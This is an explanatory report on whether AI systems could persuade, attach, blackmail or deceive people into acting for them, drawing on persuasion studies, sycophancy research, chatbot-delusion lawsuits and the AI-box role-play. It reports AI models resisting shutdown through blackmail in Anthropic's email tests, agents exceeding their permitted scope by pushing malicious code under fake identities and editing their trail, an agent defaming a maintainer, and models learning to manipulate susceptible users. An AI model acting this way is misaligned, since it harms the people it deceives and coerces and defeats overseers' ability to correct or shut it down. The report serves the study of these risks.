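More recently, the watchdog group Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip company Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews its own research, also lists extremist groups that use AI to recruit more people, but cautions that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

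### The Reddit trial

The main evidence on the other side comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts there that posted AI-written comments. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, April 2025) reported that these comments were better than human ones at changing people's minds.

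*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, puts the AI accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The accounts used GPT-4o, now an old model. OpenAI had earlier paid contractors to rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, and they placed it at only about the 78th percentile. However, the contractors judged how good the arguments looked, while the Zurich trial counted people who said they had changed their minds.

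The AI accounts also used false identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a third a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some of the AI's advantage may have come from inventing whichever life story suited the argument, which an honest human commenter can't do. The ranking also compares the AI with ordinary users, who decide how much effort to put into a comment.

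None of the people the AI argued with had agreed to take part in an experiment, and some may have confided in it believing it was a fellow victim. The researchers abandoned the trial after a public outcry. Reddit then allowed the forum's moderators to release the AI's comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed their use of invented identities and claims of authority. Linch considers the trial unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because an AI trying to take over would also lie.

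More importantly, the forum's users have asked strangers to change their minds and come back to read the replies, so the AI had their attention before it wrote anything. The accounts concealed that they were run by an AI, but they argued openly. This makes the trial much closer to the open conversation in Kalla's experiment than to the eight weeks of covert persuasion, and the two results are easy to reconcile. Even outside a laboratory, an AI can change people's minds when they are willing to have the argument, but few people are as willing as the users of r/ChangeMyView.

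### How good are AI persuaders in practice?

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. The field evidence supports him on attention but is more mixed on existing opinions, because one open conversation moved many people on a policy they already had a view about. Party loyalty seems firmer, since American voters moved so little in the election experiment.

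His argument also covers only rational persuasion, and it is less reassuring about deception. An employee will probably read a message that seems to come from her manager, whoever wrote it.

Tadepalli describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to listen, read long, dense paragraphs, and trust the AI by default. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) add in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies measure attitudes under "enforced exposure" and don't consider whether people regard political outreach by AI as legitimate. Participants have to finish the conversation to be paid, whereas a voter who resents getting a text from a machine can delete it.

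Tadepalli also suggests that people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is less convincing, because people usually join survey panels for the money and often don't know which issue they will be asked about.

Linch tries to rate AI's overall persuasive ability on a scale with four levels, from lowest to highest: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and clearly superhuman. Linch's best guess, with moderate uncertainty, is that the AI systems of September 2026 were between the first two levels.

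Linch is rating something much broader than the skill tested in experiments where AI out-argued champion debaters, so the two findings need not conflict. His rating covers grabbing attention, building relationships, deceiving people and shaping what whole communities believe, so someone who argues brilliantly but can't get anyone to listen would rate as a mediocre persuader.

Linch trusts the impression that real-world effects are small more than the experiments. This isn't obviously right, since small effects may also mean that few people have seriously tried. AI companies would risk a scandal if their chatbots secretly campaigned for a party, and political campaigns have only begun to use AI that can hold a conversation. The lack of visible effects is good evidence about what people have done with AI persuasion so far, but weaker evidence about what an AI could do if it tried to gain power.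 Linch also acknowledges that the experiments and real-world use may not have shown everything the latest models can do.

### Does an AI need to reach the public?

People who take the takeover scenario seriously can accept nearly all of this and still worry. A 1.7% reply rate ruins a campaign that needs millions of votes, but it matters much less to an AI that needs one engineer to lift a security restriction, especially if she works with that AI all day.

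Some people also have to pay attention to strangers as part of their job. AISI describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers routinely read code from strangers, so the model didn't have to win the maintainer's attention first. Employers read job applications from strangers too, and state-linked groups have used AI to invent applicants and get them hired as IT workers in Western companies.

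The other reply is that people now come to chatbots on their own. Chen and colleagues cite one estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If covert persuasion changed the answers of 1% of users, a chatbot with 1,000,000 users would change 10,000 answers, nearly three times as many as the texting campaign in the example above. But the true effect may be zero, and a company that did this to millions of people would have to keep it secret from its own staff and outside researchers.

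Covert persuasion seems to work much better when people ask the AI for help with a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants browsed a catalogue of real e-books and picked one to keep. When a chatbot was free to promote certain titles in any way, 61.2% of participants chose one of them, far more than when those titles only appeared among the results. They valued their choice about as much as other participants did, judging by how many preferred the book to a dollar in cash.

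Picking an e-book is a low-stakes decision, and few people have strong feelings about it beforehand. But much of what an AI would want from people may resemble this more than a change of political opinion. For example, a manager might ask an assistant which software to install or which supplier to use, and the AI could recommend the option that suits its own plans. The manager started the conversation, wants an answer and may have no prior view.

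Some go further and expect that people won't be able to avoid AI influence at all. The online post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which an AI influences a person's close allies, their constituents and nearly everything they see on social media. Someone who refused to talk to such an AI would still hear its arguments from people they trust. The post also casts doubt on whether the truth would win out, because people have a poor record of rejecting what trusted and intelligent people around them believe.

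The argument assumes an AI that already shapes most of what a person reads and hears. The low reply rates of 2026 would not matter if an AI had that much reach, but campaigns and propagandists have found such reach very hard to gain.

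## Can a long relationship give an AI a stronger hold on a person?

Weeks of daily conversation can make people attached to an AI, and some long-term users come to depend on a chatbot or share delusions with it. There is much less evidence that an AI can use that attachment to control people, because researchers have mostly measured attachment and harm, not whether attached people do what the AI asks.

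The retired investor in the opening scenario talks with an AI every evening for a year and then moves his savings into an account it controls. In the first weeks he tells it about a quarrel with his son and his fear of running out of money. It successfully helps him with a tax form and an insurance claim, which gives him some reason to trust it with bigger questions. Soon he asks it first out of habit, and after a few months he finds it hard to decide anything without it. He also talks less to the people who might have advised him against moving his savings.

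El-Sayed and colleagues regard this kind of prolonged, two-way exchange as a new risk. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most persuasion experiments can't detect it because they compare attitudes before and after a single session. Wardle and her co-authors reread the transcripts of an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was gullible. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows," one told it. Talking to the chatbot for a year might change or confirm that opinion.

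### What a few weeks of conversation do

The best evidence on attachment comes from a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers directly adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. This gave finer control than written instructions. Each participant talked with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or British politics.

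At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But over the month, participants grew sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness increased faster with the warm versions. They came to want the AI more while enjoying it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. They also felt less understood by the AI over time.

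At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked with it only once, but Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random.

They also sorted participants into four profiles, according to whether liking and wanting had gone up or down. In 23% of participants, wanting had risen while liking fell. About one more person fitted this profile for every 23 who talked with a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had warm, personal conversations instead of cold, political ones. So most of the 23% would probably have fitted the profile with a cold AI too. Random ups and downs in people's ratings may also have put some of them there, since everyone had to fall into one of the four profiles.

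People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the AI, and less attached to the warmest one. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that moderate version. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations mostly made no difference, which suggests that in the first month people respond more to an AI's manner than to what it knows about them.

A smaller trial found even less sign of a strong hold. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks, and the two groups showed no significant difference in loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

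Users of companion apps choose to talk to a chatbot, unlike people in trials, who do so because researchers ask them to. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises studies of these users, including some who use Replika. Many describe friendship and support, but some find it hard to stop. One group was both less lonely and more likely to report problematic use. Some users felt intense loss when Replika's maker changed the app.

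*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit which found that five of six major companion apps responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, and that these messages kept people talking for longer. This is direct evidence that a chatbot can use a social bond to change what someone does, though staying a little longer in a chat is a small sacrifice.

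### How training on approval produces flattery

A chatbot can learn to flatter people without anyone intending it. Developers collect people's ratings of answers and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the preference model scores highly. People tend to like agreement and praise, so the training rewards both.

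*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained directly on the approval of simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. If a model manipulated every susceptible user and an inspector read 100 of these conversations at random, the inspector would find two bad conversations on average, but would find none about 13% of the time.

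*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

They then tested whether one of Anthropic's own preference models would encourage such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers from a chatbot, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select among the responses. The selected responses were about as harmful as the full set. This suggests that Anthropic's training did not reward the behaviour as strongly as raw user approval would have, but did little to discourage it.

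The timing of the ratings makes the problem worse. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when a warm AI is most appealing. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much their behavior encouraged a relationship with the user, and scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user and shows that a chatbot that favours agreement can still make that user confident in false beliefs. Making the chatbot stick to facts reduces the problem but does not remove it.

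Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that his colleagues are plotting against him, and his chatbot mentions only true facts that fit the suspicion. Each fact is twice as likely to turn up if there is a plot, so each one doubles his odds. After five facts the odds are 32 to 1, and he is 97% sure. His arithmetic is correct, but he has wrongly assumed that the chatbot would have mentioned contrary facts just as readily.

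### How often chatbots distort people's judgment

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, also measured how common such conversations are. They had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| The user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | 0.3% | 300 |
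| The AI's replies could severely distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| The user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| The user showed signs of having acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software.

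The AI seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often, users asked it to confirm a belief, and it did. Other users asked what to do or say, received a complete script, and sent it to a partner or relative word for word. Some regretted it and told the AI "it wasn't me". Signs of actual harm were more common when the user was strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority.

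The rate per conversation is a poor guide to how many people are affected. If the conversations that could severely distort beliefs were spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one of them that year. They are probably concentrated among far fewer people, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell, because they examined each conversation in isolation. They would also have missed anyone whose judgment slipped gradually over months, and anyone who regretted taking the AI's advice but never told the AI.

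### When chatbots reinforce delusions

Some users have come to believe that their chatbot is conscious, that they have made a historic discovery with it, or that enemies are watching them. The press calls this "AI psychosis", although it is not a recognised diagnosis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically.

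The chatbots flattered the user or affirmed the user's ideas in more than 70% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues recruited many of the participants through a support group, so we can learn from the logs what severe cases look like, but not how common they are.

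Nobody has a reliable count of delusions linked to chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* reports that the Human Line Project, a charity for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, and the paper notes that researchers have not yet established that chatbots cause psychosis.

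A few lawsuits go further and allege that a chatbot directed someone's actions. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, who was 36. As O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, the suit alleges that Jonathan came to see Google's chatbot Gemini as his wife, and believed it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. It also alleges that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident", and that he went to the area armed, to intercept a truck that never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, the suit alleges that his decline lasted about two months.

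In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, in which case the reminders did not break the story's hold on him.

Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in 2025. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

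These remain allegations, and earlier cases against chatbot companies have not produced findings of fact either. *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge let most of a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's death go ahead. The judge did not decide whether the claims were true. Fortune (2026) reports that Google and a companion-chatbot company settled several similar suits in January 2026, so no court will test the evidence in those cases.

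If the allegations in the Gavalas case are true, a chatbot persuaded a man to travel armed to a particular place for its sake, which is closer to the takeover scenario than any experiment has come. But there was no truck, and nothing he did there could have given the AI any power. The case would show how far a person might go for an AI, but not that an AI could direct him to do something useful to it.

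### The GPT-4o protests

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o. OpenAI itself had called the older model's style "overly flattering", according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, and VentureBeat reports that they valued the model's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within 24 hours. Some users said that nobody had ever supported them before, a reason for the attachment that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called "heartbreaking".

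OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some customers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that it had since made newer models friendlier and easier to customise. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but with 800 million weekly users, that could be several hundred thousand people. The figure may also understate how many users were attached to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

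The users protested again. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, although developers could still reach the retired models through its programming interface (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

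Much of this looks like customers defending a product they liked. People also campaign to save television series and discontinued foods, and some GPT-4o users had built their work around the model. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o organised or requested the campaign.

Some users, however, seem to have cared about the AI for its own sake. Most of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, and several users feared that OpenAI would erase a conscious being. They devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next. One believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against AIs and that its employees had to die. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm version of the AI raised participants' belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points out of 100, though most still didn't believe it. People who think an AI can suffer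 may be more reluctant to let anyone switch it off.

If an AI wanted to stay in use, it might not matter whether its supporters acted as defenders or as customers. In August 2025, their complaints took a single day to change OpenAI's decision about which model to run. But the pressure worked only while keeping the model cost OpenAI little, and it failed once most people had moved on. People who want a model back also won't necessarily take orders from it.

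### Would it work on most people, and on purpose?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites "AI psychosis" as clear evidence that existing AIs can "hack" people. It acknowledges that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that more typical people will also be affected as models get smarter.

The cases show that some people will wreck their lives over a conversation with today's AI. But the cases became known because they were extreme, so they are poor evidence about everyone else. In the four-week trial of ordinary adults, a warm AI shifted most measures of attachment by 10 points or less. Familiarity with AI may even protect people, since frequent AI users were harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues.

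But typical people can become vulnerable. Jonathan Gavalas was going through a divorce when he turned to Gemini for comfort. Most people go through something similar at some point, and an AI they talk to every day would be there when it happened.

Greater intelligence also may not make a model more dangerous in this way. A smarter model might be better at drawing people in, but it might also be better at noticing a delusion and challenging it. Whether it draws people in or challenges their delusions depends largely on what its developers reward.

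Deliberately controlling people is harder still than accidentally harming them. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially distorting users' beliefs, the user had usually chosen the direction and the AI had agreed. An AI with its own plan would have to lead such people in a direction they hadn't chosen, and a user who stays because the AI agrees with them might leave when it stops. Regular use alone doesn't seem to be enough, since eight weeks of covert persuasion in Kalla's study had almost no effect. People with delusions would also be unreliable helpers, because they tend to alarm their families and attract the police.

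An AI could partly get around this by choosing its targets. The models that Williams and Carroll trained found the susceptible 2% without being instructed to. An AI with hundreds of millions of users could search for people who already wanted to do something useful to it, and then encourage them. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable AI, like GPT-4o, that brings several talented admirers together to act on its behalf. But the commenter has noticed few engineers or security experts among the people who fall for chatbots.

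Users who depend on an AI but are not deluded may be a better model for deliberate control. Someone who sends the AI's scripts word for word already lets the AI decide what to say, so it can change the script without having to argue for the change. The retired investor could be sane and still move his savings if he has spent a year asking the AI what to do with his money and its advice has always been good.

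## Could an AI threaten or trick a person into acting for it?

AI agents have already tried to pressure and trick people into acting for them, but the best-documented attempts on real targets failed. In 2026, two maintainers of open-source software, who decide which changes go into a program, each refused code that an AI agent was pushing them to accept. Tricks may be more dangerous than pressure, because someone who doesn't notice a trick has no reason to resist or report it.

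### What a threat needs

The official in the opening scenario holds off an inquiry because the AI knows about his affair. The threat works only if he wants to keep the affair secret, believes the AI can reveal it and will stay silent if he obeys, and tells nobody he is being threatened.

An AI could easily learn what someone wants to hide. An assistant that handles their email can read about an affair, and people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. The AI could also invent a scandal and fake the evidence, but as such fakes become more common, it gets easier for the person to dismiss even a true story as fake.

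The AI can show that it knows about the affair by quoting one of his messages back to him. But he may be able to shut it down before it carries out the threat, and a blackmail message gives him a strong reason to do so. The threat would still work after a shutdown only if another copy of the AI or a human accomplice held the secret out of his reach, and if he believed this.

The AI's promise to stay silent is the hardest part to make believable. He can't check that the AI has deleted its copies, and by giving in he shows that threats work on him. He has some reason to expect silence, since revealing the affair would end the AI's hold over him. But that hold also gives the AI a reason to make another demand. A blackmailer with a reputation for keeping its word would be easier to believe, but an AI that threatens people privately can't easily build one, because its victims don't know about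 each other.

Shame may keep a blackmailed employee from reporting the threat. But he can tell a security officer without telling his wife, and his employer can encourage this by promising not to punish people who come forward. With each new demand, he may decide that he would rather confess, although obeying makes confessing harder. Once he has blocked an inquiry for the AI, he has committed misconduct that could get him fired, and the AI can threaten to reveal that too.

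### Would an AI resort to blackmail?

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests that placed 16 models from several developers in made-up workplaces. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* describes the best-known test. Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company and was told to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In 96 of 100 runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair. "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential," it wrote.

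*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the rates for several other developers' models. *From 8B to Frontier*, an online post, reports a rerun of the test on 22 models, many of them newer.

| Developer | Rate in Anthropic's 2025 tests | Rate for a later model in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 96% (Claude Opus 4) | 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-4.1) | 0% (GPT-5.5) |
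| Google | 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 95% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek | 79% (DeepSeek-R1) | 99% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

Meta's Llama 4 was an exception in the original tests, at 12%.

The setting was highly artificial. Anthropic's researchers deliberately made the models choose between failing at their goal and doing harm, whereas a real assistant could usually argue its case or ask someone else. They also acknowledged that mentioning the affair so close to the shutdown plan may have encouraged the models to use it. Because the executive was fictional, the tests measured how readily a model makes a threat, not whether anyone would obey it. A real executive might have shut the AI down at once.

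Artificial settings probably don't explain all the behaviour. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports more than 600,000 test runs on 23 models, in which researchers switched features of the situation on and off. Roughly half of the change in how often models broke the rules came from features that would matter to an AI pursuing a goal, such as a threat to its continued operation. A conflict between a model's aims and those of the people in charge raised the rate by a factor of about 1.5. The other half of the change came from features such as how clearly the instructions ruled out misbehaviour.

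Instructions also affected how often some models resorted to blackmail in the rerun. Telling GPT-4.1 not to jeopardise human safety cut its blackmail rate from 91% to 9%, but the same instruction cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate only from 99% to 64%. The newest Claude and GPT models in the rerun stayed at 0% or 1% even when told that no human would review their actions.

These rates may be low partly because models recognised the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in its replies, and CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* reports that the earlier Sonnet 4.5 described it as "specifically designed to see if I'll compromise my ethics". A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test might behave differently with a real executive.

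Training can also lower a model's blackmail rate on a test without fixing its wider misbehavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later Claude models did.

In experiments on an older model, training it to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better. This improved the blackmail score just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the training material, and the model also behaved better in a broader set of tests. Anthropic therefore seems to have made real progress, even if the blackmail score alone is weak evidence of it.

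### Two maintainers who refused

Early in 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the change. The agent researched his past work and personal information, then published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. He describes this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database has republished.

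Shambaugh did not give in. He explained the project's rules to the agent in the public discussion and wrote about the attack under his own name. Later he asked the agent's anonymous operator to shut it down and the code-hosting site GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The agent apologised and has since stopped posting on GitHub.

The operator came forward in mid-February and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he apologised and called the project a "social experiment". He had let the agent run for six days after the post appeared. In a later post, also in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person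 wrote it while posing as an AI.

Shambaugh regards the attack as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software. It was badly designed as coercion because the agent did the damage first and had little left to threaten him with. It might still intimidate other maintainers deciding whether to reject an agent's code. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when people had read its post rather than his. These commenters chose to speak up, so they are a poor guide to what most readers thought.

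He had no damaging secret for the agent to use, but he thinks such an attack would already work "against the right person". He adds that an innocent person might pay to stop a false accusation that came with a convincing fake picture.

The second case, the July 2026 incident in AISI's cybersecurity test, involved deception as well as pressure. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve its malicious code. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

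The agent also contacted other people directly and tried to get them to run harmful code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment built for dangerous software. AISI found no evidence that the agent's actions had caused real harm.

AISI ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive people or forbidden it.

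The conditions were unusual, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI can't say how common such behaviour would be elsewhere, or whether the agent always understood it was dealing with real people.

Both maintainers could turn down a stranger's code without losing anything, whereas the official with the affair would lose a great deal by refusing. AISI is only partly reassured by the outcome, because in several cases the attempt failed only because a person was alert, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

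### When the adviser has a hidden aim

People are much less alert to deception when it comes from an assistant they have asked for advice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants. Each person considered three imaginary situations, either about what to buy or about how to cope with an emotional problem such as criticism at work. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably didn't exist or one with hidden running costs.

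Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of steering participants toward a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of manipulative tactics from psychology.

People switched to a harmful option in about 60% of purchase decisions with either manipulative version, and in 28% or 36% with the helpful version (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional situations, they switched in about 42% of decisions with the manipulative versions and 13% with the helpful one. So the hidden aim changed roughly a quarter to a third of decisions.

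The list of tactics did not clearly increase the number of harmful choices, and it may have made the assistant easier to detect. In the purchase situations, 29% of participants who talked with the assistant that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the simpler manipulative assistant. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10% noticed anything with either version. Most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful.

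These rates probably overstate how easily people would make serious mistakes. The participants were choosing among unbranded products for an imaginary person and had nothing to lose. The assistant also had the results of their personality questionnaires. But a newer model than GPT-4o might be more convincing. Gausen (2025) reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that AI beat humans at deception in AISI's research. That research also covered persuasion and relationships, and involved nearly 100,000 people in total.

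Losses from AI-assisted fraud reflect harm to real victims, but they can't show how often deception succeeds, because few people report failed attempts and many victims stay silent. Losses can also grow without anyone becoming easier to fool. A fraudster who sends 10,000 messages and deceives one person in 1,000 has ten victims. If AI lets him send a million messages for the same money, he will have 1,000 victims at the same success rate.

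An AI that needs money, or access to a company, no matter which one, could likewise benefit from contacting many people. That helps much less if it needs one particular engineer, who may report the first suspicious message and be on guard against the next.

### Many victims or one

Coercion is harder to scale than deception. Someone who follows bad advice may never learn that the AI had a hidden aim, but anyone who is threatened knows it and has a motive to expose whoever made the threat. One report can start an investigation that uncovers the other victims, and this becomes more likely as more people are threatened. Paying people instead would give them less of a grievance.

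An AI may need only one victim if that person controls something important. This argument is most convincing when a single act is enough. If a frightened technician leaves a network connection open overnight and confesses in the morning, the confession may come too late. The argument is much less convincing when the victim has to keep cooperating, as an official would if he had to suppress an inquiry for months while his colleagues wondered why.

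An AI that can approach thousands of people can look for the few who will give in, but each approach adds to the risk that someone reports it. An AI that needs the one person who can approve a change can't choose its target, and if that person refuses, it may lose both the approval and its secrecy. Organisations can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve important changes, so that the AI would have to threaten or deceive both.

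## How much more persuasive than humans could an AI become?

An AI could probably become clearly more persuasive than any human, but there is no good evidence that it could become impossible to resist. The two software maintainers' refusals in 2026 and the experiments with debaters and fundraisers don't show how persuasive AI could become, because future systems may be much better at persuasion than the ones involved. People have therefore had to base their estimates on role-plays, history and arguments about how minds work.

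### What would count as evidence

The scale of persuasive ability described earlier runs from sub-human persuasion to complete control of another person's body. Each level would need its own kind of evidence.

| Level | What the AI could do | What would demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-human | Explain a well-supported fact convincingly, but sell less than a good salesperson | It does worse than ordinary sales staff with customers who are free to leave |
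| Ordinary human | Persuade as well as a good car salesman, or a friend who really wants something | Customers assigned to it at random spend as much of their own money as those assigned to good sales staff |
| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a new cause | Its followers stay for years at real cost to themselves, in several unrelated places |
| Hypnotic, weaker version | Do the same with a great many people at once | Messages written for each person win far more committed followers than the best single message |
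| Hypnotic, stronger version | Get people to do some things they would never normally do | People who know what is coming, and lose a lot by giving in, often give in anyway |
| Arbitrary control | Produce any action the body can perform | A researcher picks a movement beforehand, and the right sound produces it in people who are trying to keep still |

The charity experiment came close to testing the second level, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than buying a car.

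Dramatic stories about chatbot users are poor evidence that AI has reached the higher levels of persuasive ability. Suppose one person in a million would take up an all-consuming cause after any long, friendly correspondence. A chatbot with 800 million users would then have 800 converts without being unusually persuasive. To show that an AI was as persuasive as a charismatic leader, researchers would have to choose the cause and the people in advance, then compare those people with similar people who talked to a different AI. No ethics committee is likely to approve that experiment, which may be one reason people still discuss the AI-box game from 2002.

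### The AI-box experiments

In the early 2000s, some people discussing future AI online thought that researchers could contain a dangerous system in a "box", meaning hardware whose only link to the world was a text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, replied that an AI smarter than humans would persuade someone to let it out. His opponents said that they could always say no.

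Yudkowsky proposed to test this by role-play. He would play the AI and a doubter would play the "gatekeeper", and they would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still hadn't released the AI, Yudkowsky would pay him. He played against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both released the AI. The second game took about four hours, according to Yudkowsky's email *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), so McFadzean kept talking long after he was free to stop.

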